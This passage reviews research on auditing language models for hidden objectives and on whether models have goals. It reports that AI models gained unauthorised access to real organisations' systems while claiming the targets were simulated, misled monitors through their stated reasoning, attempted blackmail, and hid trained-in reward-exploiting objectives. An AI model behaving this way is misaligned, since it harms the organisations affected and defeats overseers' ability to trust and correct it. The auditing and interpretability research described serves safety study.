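All the successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in one of the collections they received. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it.

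Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that were most active at the final full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one whose strongest examples in the training data were the documents about reward models.

Team 2 collected strange behaviours in conversation, listed them in a prompt and found a similar feature among the eight most active. Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answer as a private note about what the model should remember not to mention, then let the model finish it. Some of the hundreds of completions referred to reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for. Just before running that search, the team found the documents by accident when it looked up a fictional person's name that recurred in them.

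Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but they identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. Without the training data, they couldn't rule out that somebody had trained in each behaviour separately. Marks and colleagues believe the task was possible through conversation alone, because the model described all 52 errors when asked directly about the Oxford study.

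The times in the table are a poor guide to which tools work best. Anthropic had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but made one member a separate team, Team 1, because that person solved the problem before most of the others were awake. The teams also differed in size and experience, and the one that failed had no access to the data or the model's weights.

### Reading the model or searching the text

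Team 1's result may reflect a superficial similarity between texts rather than knowledge the model had but did not disclose. Marks and colleagues gave the same sentence to a small, separate text-matching model, which ranked the training documents by similarity. One of the invented documents came 20th. This search did not use the model under investigation, so it could not have drawn on that model's hidden knowledge. The autoencoder feature may have responded for the same reason, which is that the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving badly.

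The autoencoder did better when the model was only displaying one of its habits. Searching the data for text like a recipe with misplaced chocolate returns other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some about errors in reward models. Two of these features were also active on 96% and 91% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary conversations. This is better evidence that the model represents the concept even when the conversation isn't about it, though the researchers decided to check that marker only after seeing one of the features active there.

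The researchers also tested whether the features influence behaviour. Anthropic writes that switching the features on and off shows that they cause the chocolate to appear, but the results in the paper are less clear. Steering with the features had large effects on the biased text, but strengthening the feature made that text less likely for some errors, and the researchers could not explain why.

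*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The new model also exploited the errors held out of training, although a version trained only on high-scoring example answers did so less. The new model revealed less about its hidden objective than Marks's model did. Questions in unusual formats almost never drew information from it, but had done so in up to 11% of attempts on Marks's model.

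Other researchers had trained an autoencoder on the ordinary Llama model, without the invented documents, and one of its features did respond. It was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended films or urged people to vote, all behaviours that reward models rate highly according to the documents. It was also active on the documents. In the ordinary Llama model, though, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who found it might not have guessed what it represented in the model trained on the documents.

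### Words on the lens

The Jacobian lens, which ranks words by how strongly an activation disposes a model to say them, gives a more direct reading of Marks's model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied it at the start of the model's answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words when the prompt invited one of the trained habits, and almost as often when the prompt was a question such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for any prompt in a comparison model without the planted objective. The logit lens, applied to Marks's model at the same points, showed neither word.

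The researchers knew which two words to count, but an auditor would have had to notice them in a list made up mostly of words like "assistant" and "chat".

The words might also come from the training documents rather than the objective. The same paper examined another model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and found words such as "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests. Much of this signal was already present after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating. Applying the lens to Marks's model at the equivalent stage, after it was trained on documents about the errors but before it learned to exploit them, would show whether "reward" and "bias" reflect the objective or the documents.

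### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a short text z. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error,

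L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its errors, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a better reconstruction. The researchers report the quality as 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), h̄ is (0, 0) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Guessing the average would have given an error of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the score is 0.92. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

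A text can get a good score without being true or even readable. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 had guessed what a language model might be thinking as it read a passage. They then checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, which suggests their ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

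The texts contain made-up content, such as quotations that are not in the input. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The verbaliser is a language model, so it may also infer things that the activation does not contain.

Editing the verbaliser's text can test whether what it describes affects the model's behaviour. In one case, a prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. The example is fragile, because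 small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour and the effect does not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the audit of Marks's model with a language model as the auditor. The researchers trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that included none of the invented documents. Auditors that could not search the training data found the cause of the odd behaviour in 12% to 15% of attempts with the natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found texts that described this as a known bias of reward models.

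The auditor still missed the answer at least 85% of the time, but this is progress, because human team 4 had failed without the training data. The sparse autoencoder did not help. It had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. Auditors whose only searchable data was the collection containing the invented documents did well without an autoencoder, because they often searched for "reward model" almost immediately.

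The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained the story of the Oxford study, and it might have recalled the story instead of reading it from the activation. However, autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. This counts against recall, because it shows that what the verbaliser writes depends on the activation it receives.

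### Fifty-six hidden behaviours

A tool that works on one model may work only because of how that model was trained. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter their users, some have a secret political loyalty, and some praise the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. To make the four versions, the researchers implanted the behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

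An automated investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The two best tools raised this above 50%, and neither looks inside the model. In both, a second language model writes many varied prompts for the target, which either continues a plain text or plays the user. When the model that favors Anthropic played the user, it revealed this bias by writing messages from people who said they worked there.

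Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, did best among the tools that use a model's internal states. Steering came next, and sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped less. Results varied widely between cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, activation oracles raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. *AuditBench* appeared two months before natural language autoencoders and did not test them.

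Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained the answer. Often it did, but the investigator still failed because it used good tools only a few times, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour without recognising it as its target. Some of the low scores therefore reflect the investigator's judgement rather than a lack of information in the activations.

The way models were taught the behaviour also affected how easily it could be discovered. Before the training against confession, models taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models taught with example conversations. The models taught with documents were still easier to audit after that training. A model that has read a description of its own behaviour can apparently repeat it, so it has more to report than a model that has only practised the behaviour.

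### One objective or many habits

Marks's model also exploited the five held-out errors, which rules out the simplest alternative to an objective, that it learned 47 separate habits. It could still have learned a single broad habit of doing whatever it has read that reward models score highly. Marks and colleagues would count this habit as an objective because the behaviour extends to new cases. Someone with a stricter definition might ask whether the model would take steps to find out what reward models score highly, or give up something else for a higher score, since it can exploit errors whenever the opportunity arises without doing either.

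The internal evidence suggests that the behaviours share a mechanism rather than being separate habits. In the replication, one feature was active on many unrelated behaviours and on the documents that connect them. Results from different layers of the original model fit this too. Activations around the middle layers carried the general idea of pleasing reward models, but two-thirds of the way through the model, the autoencoder found only particular biases. The later layers may turn the general idea into a specific behaviour, much as the maze network turned the cheese's location into a direction of travel. But nobody has shown that removing the general idea from the earlier layers would stop all the behaviours.

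A student who learns that examiners have come to dislike long introductions will drop them if she wants to please examiners and keep them if they are only a habit. Researchers could test the model in the same way by telling it that reward models no longer give higher scores for chocolate. If it kept adding chocolate but still adopted newly reported preferences, it would have both the habit and the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

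### Planted and unplanned objectives

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be unrealistically easy to audit, because a small set of documents describes exactly what is wrong with it. An objective that arises by accident, like the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right, has no such description. The model may also be unrealistically hard to audit in another respect, because the researchers trained it to hide its objective.

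Planting an objective can also leave traces that ordinary training would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models trained narrowly, for example to believe false facts about baking or to give risky financial advice. The average difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, measured on the first five tokens of unrelated web text, was enough to reveal the subject of the training. Adding this difference to the baking model's activations made that model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An automated investigator with this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only talk to the models.

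The paper attributes these traces to overfitting, because every training example shared the same theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. A tool that finds planted objectives may therefore be detecting traces of the training used to plant them, rather than the objectives themselves. This objection applies less to the results for Marks's model than to most, because the model's 52 behaviours have no common subject. However, the documents used to train those behaviours were all about reward models.

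### A case without an answer key

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which nobody had planted an objective. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In July, the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. In the September assessment, it withdrew that account and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had relied on what the models said they believed.

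In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the internet it had reached as simulated. Investigators showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. The investigators also replayed moments from the incident with changes. At one moment, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model mentioned that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model carried on in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger evidence. When a line of text stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

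No single motive explains all of this. If the model had believed the situation was simulated, strong evidence against that should have changed its behaviour at least a little. If it had been indifferent to real harm, the explicit statement should not have stopped it. Momentum may be part of the explanation. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

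Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, behaved similarly for a different reason. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice denying permission cut how often the model engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%. Most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. Someone who saw only the two models' actions could not have distinguished their motives.

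Anthropic calls the interpretability results inconclusive on their own but says they weakly suggest a gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it represented internally. In 19% of the actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the natural language autoencoder produced text indicating that they were real. In 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions about harm, the autoencoder repeatedly described it as rationalising, for example as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this description may only summarise the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated.

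A model's stated reasons can mislead automated monitors as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the investigators removed the reasoning.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly while narrowly pursuing their assigned task. It found no evidence of goals beyond that task, and no single cause in training for the biased reasoning. The models were also willing to give up the task in some circumstances. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command did not work. When investigators replayed a third incident and offered the model involved a way to quit without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of losing its intended target.

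The finding that the models had no further goals rests mainly on their behavior. Over runs of 10 to 34 hours, they never left the exercise to pursue anything else. The interpretability tools add little evidence, because an automated auditor using a natural language autoencoder missed the planted objective in at least 85% of its attempts.

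## When an internal state counts as a goal

Anthropic's investigators drew only tentative conclusions about what Mythos 5 had believed, even though they could read its reasoning, examine its activations and replay the incident with changes. More evidence might have helped, but philosophers disagree about what such evidence has to show. Some hold that a system believes or wants something only if it has the right kind of internal state. Others hold that it only has to behave in ways that beliefs and desires explain well.

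### Representationalism and interpretationism

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a mouse wants cheese if one of its internal states represents getting cheese and plays the part of a desire in producing its behaviour. Fodor set three conditions for internal states to count as beliefs and desires: they must have content that can be true or false (or, for desires, satisfied or unsatisfied), they must have effects, and everyday generalisations about belief and desire must be largely true of them. One such generalisation is that someone who wants coffee and thinks there is some in the kitchen will tend to go there.

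Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini applied these conditions to the characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character combines a language model with a file of English sentences about what the character has seen and what it wants. One character's file included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the character invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. The sentence stating this aim has content, it affects the character's plans, and anyone who reads it can predict roughly what the character will do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have desires by Fodor's standard. But programmers chose to store these aims in a file. A trained network has no such file, so a representationalist has to look for its aims in the activations.

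Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge such explanations by their accuracy, their power (whether they make predictions in many circumstances) and their tractability (whether the predictions are easy to derive). Saying that an apple falls because it wants to is tractable but has no power, since nothing besides its falling indicates when an apple has this wish. Saying that a woman buys coffee because she wants some has more power, since it also predicts that she will stop after a few cups and may buy more tomorrow.

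Language models do fairly well by these criteria. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will also say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. These answers would be hard to derive from the model's weights, but they are easy to predict if we assume the model believes what it was told. Even when a model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge by assuming it believes the claim. If its answers about everything contradicted one another, interpretationists would stop attributing beliefs to it.

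Lederman and Mahowald also argue from the ability of language models to introduce new names. Asked for a story that renames a historical figure, a model might call Robespierre "Marion Starlight". On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone by it. Either the model has such an intention, or the theory needs revising, or the new name refers to nobody. They count such naming as some evidence that language models have intentions in the interpretationist's sense, which doesn't require consciousness or much intelligence, since many philosophers would say that even fish have beliefs and desires.

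Interpretationists and strict representationalists can disagree about whether a system has a goal, even when researchers understand the system well. The Sokoban network usually gets every box onto a target, so an interpretationist can say that it wants to. A strict representationalist would require an internal state that represents that outcome, and researchers identified none.

### What makes a state a representation

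Representationalists first need to know whether a state represents anything at all. The philosopher Harding proposed three criteria: the state carries information about something, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines information with the formula

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where R is the state, z is the feature it may represent, H(z) is the uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, H(z) is 1 bit. A state that always matches the cheese's side carries 1 bit of information, one that matches it 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that matches it half the time carries none.

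Almost everything carries information about something. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available at the printing works. Yetman therefore adds three conditions. The system must be able to use the information, using it must enable behaviour towards the feature that continues despite small changes in circumstances, and the state must help cause that behaviour. A walker who finds her way with the map meets these conditions for the streets but not for the ink. If she only uses the map to mop up milk, she doesn't meet them for either.

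Representations differ from mere traces of a cause because they can be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which may not be. Smoke indicates a fire only if there is one, but a map can show a bridge that no longer exists. *Representation in large language models* leaves this criterion out because a map's accuracy doesn't by itself explain whether a journey succeeds. A walker who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. This is a fair point about explanation, but error is still a useful test. If researchers can give a network a false belief by editing a state, that state was probably doing more than recording its cause.

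Yetman's conditions apply only to states that are supposed to fit the world, whereas a goal is a state that the world is supposed to be made to fit. The philosopher Iwan Williams illustrated the difference on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast by contrasting the belief that there is beer in the fridge with the intention to put some there. If there is none, the belief is mistaken, but the intention is only unfulfilled. A state can therefore represent cheese without being a desire for it.

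### Eight features of desire

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who argue that language models do have desires, use a list of features from the philosopher Schroeder. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reproduce the list, on which a system desires an outcome if it has enough of the following features:

- It tends to do whatever it believes is likely to bring the outcome about.
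- It tends to take pleasure when the outcome seems to be the case, and displeasure when it seems not to be.
- It tends to believe that the outcome is good.
- It tends to attend to reasons for having the outcome.
- It tends to desire what is good.
- It tends to desire what it needs to survive and reproduce.
- It normally desires pleasure and is averse to pain.
- Information about whether the outcome is the case tends to capture its attention.

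The list leaves open how many features are enough for desire. A language model without a body might act to bring about an outcome, judge it good and pay attention to news about it, yet feel no pleasure and have no need to reproduce. Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the model desires anything.

The features are probably not equally important. Chalmers thinks the link between desire, belief and action is plausibly part of what it is to desire something. A monk who wants no children still has desires, but it is hard to see why a state would count as a desire if it would never move anyone to act, even when acting was easy and had no downside. Evidence that a model acts to bring about an outcome should therefore count for more than evidence that it seeks to survive.

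### Function vectors, rhymes and intentions

A diner may want a second dessert and intend not to order one. Intentions are closer to action than desires are, and Williams asks whether language models have any. He examines two candidates. One is the function vector, an internal state that seems to specify a task. Suppose a prompt reads "hot, cold; tall, short; fast," and the model continues with "slow". Researchers find the attention heads that contribute most to such answers, average each head's output over many prompts of this kind, and add the averages together:

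v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₖ,

where āᵢ is the average output of head i and k is the number of heads. Intervening on the vector can trigger or interrupt the task across a wide range of texts. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) suggests that function vectors may therefore do some of the work of intentions, because they seem to specify what the model should do rather than describe how things are.

Williams's other candidate comes from a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed one of these features and strengthened another, the line ended differently. Making the same change at other tokens had no effect.

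Williams compares both candidates with five marks of intention that he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman.

| Mark | What it requires | Do the candidates have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's function is to make the world match its content | Plausibly |
| Temporal distance | It can concern outcomes some way off | Yes, at least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstraction | Its content can be satisfied in many ways | Yes |
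| Commitment | It fits with other intentions, ends deliberation and resists reconsideration | Doubtful |
| Planning | It is a core part of a system of plans | Doubtful |

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which also follows Bratman, adds that agents track whether their attempts are succeeding and need not intend every side effect they expect. For example, a driver who intends to reach the office may expect the trip to wear down her tyres, but she does not intend that wear.

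Commitment is doubtful because the rhyme that the model doesn't use still influences the line. Here is an invented couplet:

She wiped her muddy boots upon the mat,
and by the stove she found her old black hat.

Until its last word, the second line would suit "cat" equally well. Williams thinks this kind of influence conflicts with commitment, and concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from human ones. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep alternatives open. A traveller who has decided to fly on Friday may buy a ticket she can change, so the possibility of flying another day affects how she carries out her plan.

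This reply shows that the influence of "cat" is compatible with commitment to "hat", but it doesn't show that the model is committed. A committed agent doesn't abandon its plan just because an alternative becomes slightly more attractive. Researchers could test for this by strengthening the "cat" feature a little in the middle of the line, when nothing has ruled out "hat", and seeing whether the ending changes. Changes at other tokens have failed to alter the ending, but this may not reflect the stability that commitment requires, because the model may simply retrieve the rhyme from the line break when it needs it. In that case, changes elsewhere would do nothing, however weak the model's commitment.

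Researchers also disagree about how many models plan their rhymes. *What's the plan?* (2026) steered models at the end of the preceding line, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, even in models with only a billion weights. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui decoded the coming rhyme at the line break in three model families, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The methods may explain part of the difference, because steering can make a model follow a plan it would not have formed by itself.

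*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if the same representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" will follow. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large models rarely plan far ahead.

### Representation without settled action

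In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have representations but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. They take five conditions for representation from different theories. Internal states must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

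Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing the activations changed which moves the model treated as legal. The model also did well in games that began with an opening excluded from its training. As evidence of structure, they cite a test in which GPT-3 was given the numerical codes for some reds and could then produce suitable codes for blues. They regard training as the process of selection.

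The evidence about reasoning is weaker. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that Othello-GPT succeeds partly through a patchwork of rules of thumb, and that how coherently other models represent their worlds varies. Othello-GPT still clearly meets the conditions of information and causal influence, which are enough for a modest claim of representation.

The behavior of coding agents suggests that they have goals but does not settle the question. They split a large job into parts, run tests and change their approach when a plan fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. However, users supply the goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and training may produce competing tendencies instead of a single set of aims. The dependence on users seems the least serious of these worries, because an employee sent to collect a parcel still has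 the goal of collecting it.

Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability, because a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One possible answer is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess or writing a good poem. The other is that a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the outputs. Marks and colleagues showed that training can give a model a broad aim of roughly this kind, but they trained it in deliberately, so their result doesn't show that ordinary models have one.

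Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle the question more easily than interpretationists, since researchers can inspect everything inside a language model. But if a state guides behaviour under one prompt and not under another, a representationalist also has reason to doubt that the state is a belief or desire.

### A log of what a system believes and wants

Chalmers proposes propositional interpretability, which means using interpretability to find a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case, or wanting or intending it to be. This requires identifying whole propositions and not just the active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it. It also requires identifying the attitude, since a system may want an outcome, expect it or merely suppose it for the sake of argument.

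Chalmers traces the project to a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can record nearly everything an artificial network computes. He therefore proposes a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. An extended log would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

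A system arguably has infinitely many beliefs, since anyone who believes that it is raining also believes that either it is raining or Paris is in Peru. If so, a complete log of its attitudes is impossible, but a log could list only the ones that are active or important. The limits of current methods are a bigger obstacle. Probes usually test one proposition at a time, and sparse autoencoders don't show how the concepts they find combine into propositions. A model's written reasoning already consists of propositions, but it can be false or leave out what mattered.

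Recent work has made some progress on combining concepts. One method uses separate probes to find names and countries in a model's activations and another probe to match them, so it can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But it works only for kinds of facts that researchers have chosen in advance.

Goals are harder to identify than facts with all these methods. A researcher training a probe for the position of an Othello piece can get labels from the board, but has no comparable record of a model's goals. Models deliberately given a known objective provide some labels, although a probe trained on them might detect traces of how the objective was added instead of the objective itself. Chalmers expects the whole project to take decades.

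He also anticipates the objection that machines can't believe or want anything because they have no minds. He answers it by using broader notions of representation and goals that don't require a mind. In that sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of raising it to 70. This avoids the dispute about minds, but it makes having a goal less informative, and someone worried about a language model's goals would want to know more.

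### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede think this search starts in the wrong place. A climber who believes her rope is sound may still treat it as frayed before a long drop, because a mistake would kill her. Philosophers say she accepts that the rope is frayed without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, whereas what people accept also depends on what is at stake. A state of either kind can guide action, fit with other states and occur across many subjects. They therefore argue that a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones cannot distinguish what a model believes from what it only accepts.

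They recommend studying behaviour first, while varying the model's training, standing instructions, prompt, tools and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. They draw an analogy with research on electric fish, which adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another. Scientists had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They then watched fish hunt and learned that prey produce much narrower signals. Testing those signals revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

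The objection is sound against a probe used in a single setting, but researchers can also vary the setting. They could change the length of the drop while keeping the evidence about the rope fixed, then do the reverse. If the probe's reading changed with the evidence but not with the drop, the probe would be tracking something more like belief. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for such a test would be a research task in itself, which is a reason to do the research rather than give up on probes. Gilg and colleagues did something similar for preferences by keeping tasks the same and changing the prompt's description of what the model liked.

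Anthropic's investigation of the cybersecurity incidents supports Friedman and Duede's emphasis on behaviour. The investigators learned more about the models' motives from replaying the incidents with different evidence and permissions than from examining activations. However, behaviour can mislead when a model recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, attempted blackmail only when researchers removed words such as "fake" from its J-space. Testing the model in more settings might not have revealed this if it had recognised those as tests too. Friedman and Duede accept that mechanistic tools can be useful, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about which kind of evidence should take priority.

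### Examples chosen by the researcher

Rajcic and Søgaard object to probes for goals on different grounds. Measuring goals from behaviour requires defining them, but someone can train a probe without a definition by collecting examples of systems with and without goals and hoping that the probe generalises. The probe then depends on whatever idea of a goal guided the choice of examples. By their account, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on activations from models trained with either sparse or dense feedback, and took sparse feedback to correspond to goal-directedness. An agent with sparse feedback might score only when it reaches the cheese, while one with dense feedback might score for every step towards it. Both could end up pursuing cheese, so the classifier may have learned to recognise how a model was trained rather than whether it has a goal.

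This criticism of the classifier is convincing, but it doesn't apply equally to every probe. Gilg and colleagues took their labels from the model's choices between tasks, without deciding which tasks it should like. Their method still depends on assumptions, since they selected the tasks and made the model choose, but these are easier to test than a general idea of what a goal-directed system looks like.

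Rajcic and Søgaard argue that different systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that goals are not directly encoded.

The experiment supports a much narrower conclusion. Swapping two of a network's hidden units, along with their connections, rearranges its weights without changing what it does. Ten hidden units allow more than 3.6 million such arrangements, which can make a classifier miss information that the weights contain. The experiment also tested weights across many networks, whereas most of the probes in dispute read activations within a single network. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts random points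 into two groups has a goal.

Their remaining argument is that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese even though it represents only something yellow. Chalmers raises a similar worry about beliefs and answers that an interpreter can either include facts about the environment or describe only what the system itself distinguishes. For the mouse, "it seeks yellow things" would be accurate and useful, because it predicts that the mouse will also approach a lemon.

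A goal may also have no representation of its own. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research in which brain cells in mice tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task, regardless of the destination. If artificial agents work this way, a probe for the destination could find nothing in an agent that reliably gets there. Failing to find a representation of a goal is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goal, though finding one can still be informative.

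### The cheese channels and the preference vector

The maze network's cheese-tracking channels pass the tests for representation. They carry information about where the cheese is, and later layers use it. They can also be wrong. When researchers created a false signal at an empty square, the mouse went there. But the channels are supposed to fit the world, so they are closer to a belief about where the cheese is than to a desire for it. A representationalist would have to look elsewhere for the desire, perhaps in the later layers that turn the location into movement. An interpretationist could already say that the mouse wants cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, if this predicts its moves well enough.

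The preference vector comes closer to a desire. It carries information about which tasks the model will choose, and in Gemma, steering along it controls those choices, although Gemma can also choose without it. Error is harder to define here. If the vector describes the model's preferences, it is wrong when the model consistently chooses otherwise, but if it directs the model towards a task, the model's failure to follow it doesn't make the vector wrong.

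The experiments mainly address one feature of desire, the tendency to act. They show only that Gemma picks a favoured task when offered one. They don't show whether it would work through an unpleasant task to reach a favoured one, or look for a favoured task that nobody had offered. They also give no evidence that the vector reflects commitment, since researchers read and steered it before Gemma had chosen. To test for commitment, researchers could let Gemma choose and begin a task, then offer it a slightly better one and see whether it switched.
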